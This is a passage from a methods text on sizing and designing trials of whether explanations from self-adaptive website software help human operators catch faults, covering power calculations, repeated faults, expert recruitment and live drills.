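$$n = \frac{\left[z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

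For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. If the catch rates are 50% and 70%, then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 \times 0.693 + 0.84 \times 0.678)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 93$$

The number changes quickly with the size of the difference.

| Catch rates | Operators per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
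| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

With three displays and two possible first faults, the trial has six groups and needs 558 operators. Using only the stuck sensor would reduce this to 279, but the trial would then test the explanation only where it is false. The group that answers queries during the fault would add 90 operators. Researchers must also recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. If 30% dropped out, as in the online questionnaire by Metzger and colleagues, about 800 people would have to start for 558 to finish. Far fewer would probably drop out of a paid laboratory session.

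Testing whether the explanation's effect differs between the two faults requires a separate sample-size calculation. Suppose operators with the raw data catch each fault half of the time. If the explanation raises the rate to 70% for the outdated model and lowers it to 30% for the stuck sensor, about 46 operators per group would be enough to detect the difference. If it instead has no effect with the stuck sensor but still raises the rate to 70% for the outdated model, the trial would need about 189 per group. The planned groups of 93 could therefore detect a reversal, but the trial could easily fail to detect that the benefit disappears when the data is false.

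### Repeated faults

The simplest way to reduce the number of operators is to give each one several faults. The saving depends on how strongly one operator's results resemble each other. With $m$ faults per operator and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the number needed in each group becomes

$$n_m = n \times \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With four faults and a correlation of 0.3, the number of operators needed falls from 93 to about 45. If the correlation were 1, the extra faults would add no information, because anyone who caught one would catch them all.

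The smaller trial, though, mostly measures how operators perform when they already expect faults, because the first fault puts them on guard for the other three. That could be the right thing to measure for a system that fails every day, but not for one that fails twice a year.

Researchers can keep the later faults out of the primary result and use them for secondary ones. These faults are well suited to comparing response times, diagnoses and corrections, and to estimating $d'$. Researchers could also use them to test whether an explanation helps operators recover their trust in sound adaptations after a failure, which they can't test with a single fault.

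### Experienced operators

Students are easier to recruit than professional website operators, but their results may not apply to those operators. In the Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse.

Small expert studies can show that a tool is usable, but they provide little evidence of how often it works. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues had one expert in self-adaptive systems try their history-based explanations, along with controls for steering the software. The expert could retrieve explanations and influence decisions. This is a useful check before a larger study, but one success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate.

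Even with 20 experts per group, a trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%. A company with 20 engineers in total would do better to have them try the faults before the main trial and report any that would be obvious or impossible in real work. Each engineer could then work through several faults with the best one or two displays. If their results point in the opposite direction from the students', researchers should not assume that the larger trial's findings apply to professionals.

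### Drills on live systems

A drill tests operators in their normal surroundings, with habits formed over months. The company might feed a false response time to the adaptation software on a quiet afternoon and see who notices. Researchers could randomly vary which display the operator has during the drill.

Real users would suffer if nobody caught the fault, so the drill needs a safeguard. A separate program could measure the true response time and restore the servers as soon as that time passed the limit. The safeguard would have to stay hidden from the operator until the drill ended, because its alert would reveal the fault. It would also end many drills before slower operators had time to notice the fault, and researchers should treat those cases as censored. It would be safer to replay recorded traffic on a copy of the website and show the results on the operator's usual screens, but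 this works only if the operator believes the site is real.

Drills produce data slowly. Comparing two displays with 93 operators each takes 186 drills. A team of 20 operators, each drilled once every three months, would need more than two years to complete them, and only the first 20 drills would be first failures. Operators would also warn each other, so later drills would hardly be a surprise.

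A few drills could still check whether the laboratory results are realistic. Suppose 60% of operators using the company's current display catch the stuck sensor in the simulator, but only 3 of 15 catch it in unannounced drills. The difference between the displays might still hold, but the company would have a strong reason not to rely on the operator as its main protection against a stuck sensor.
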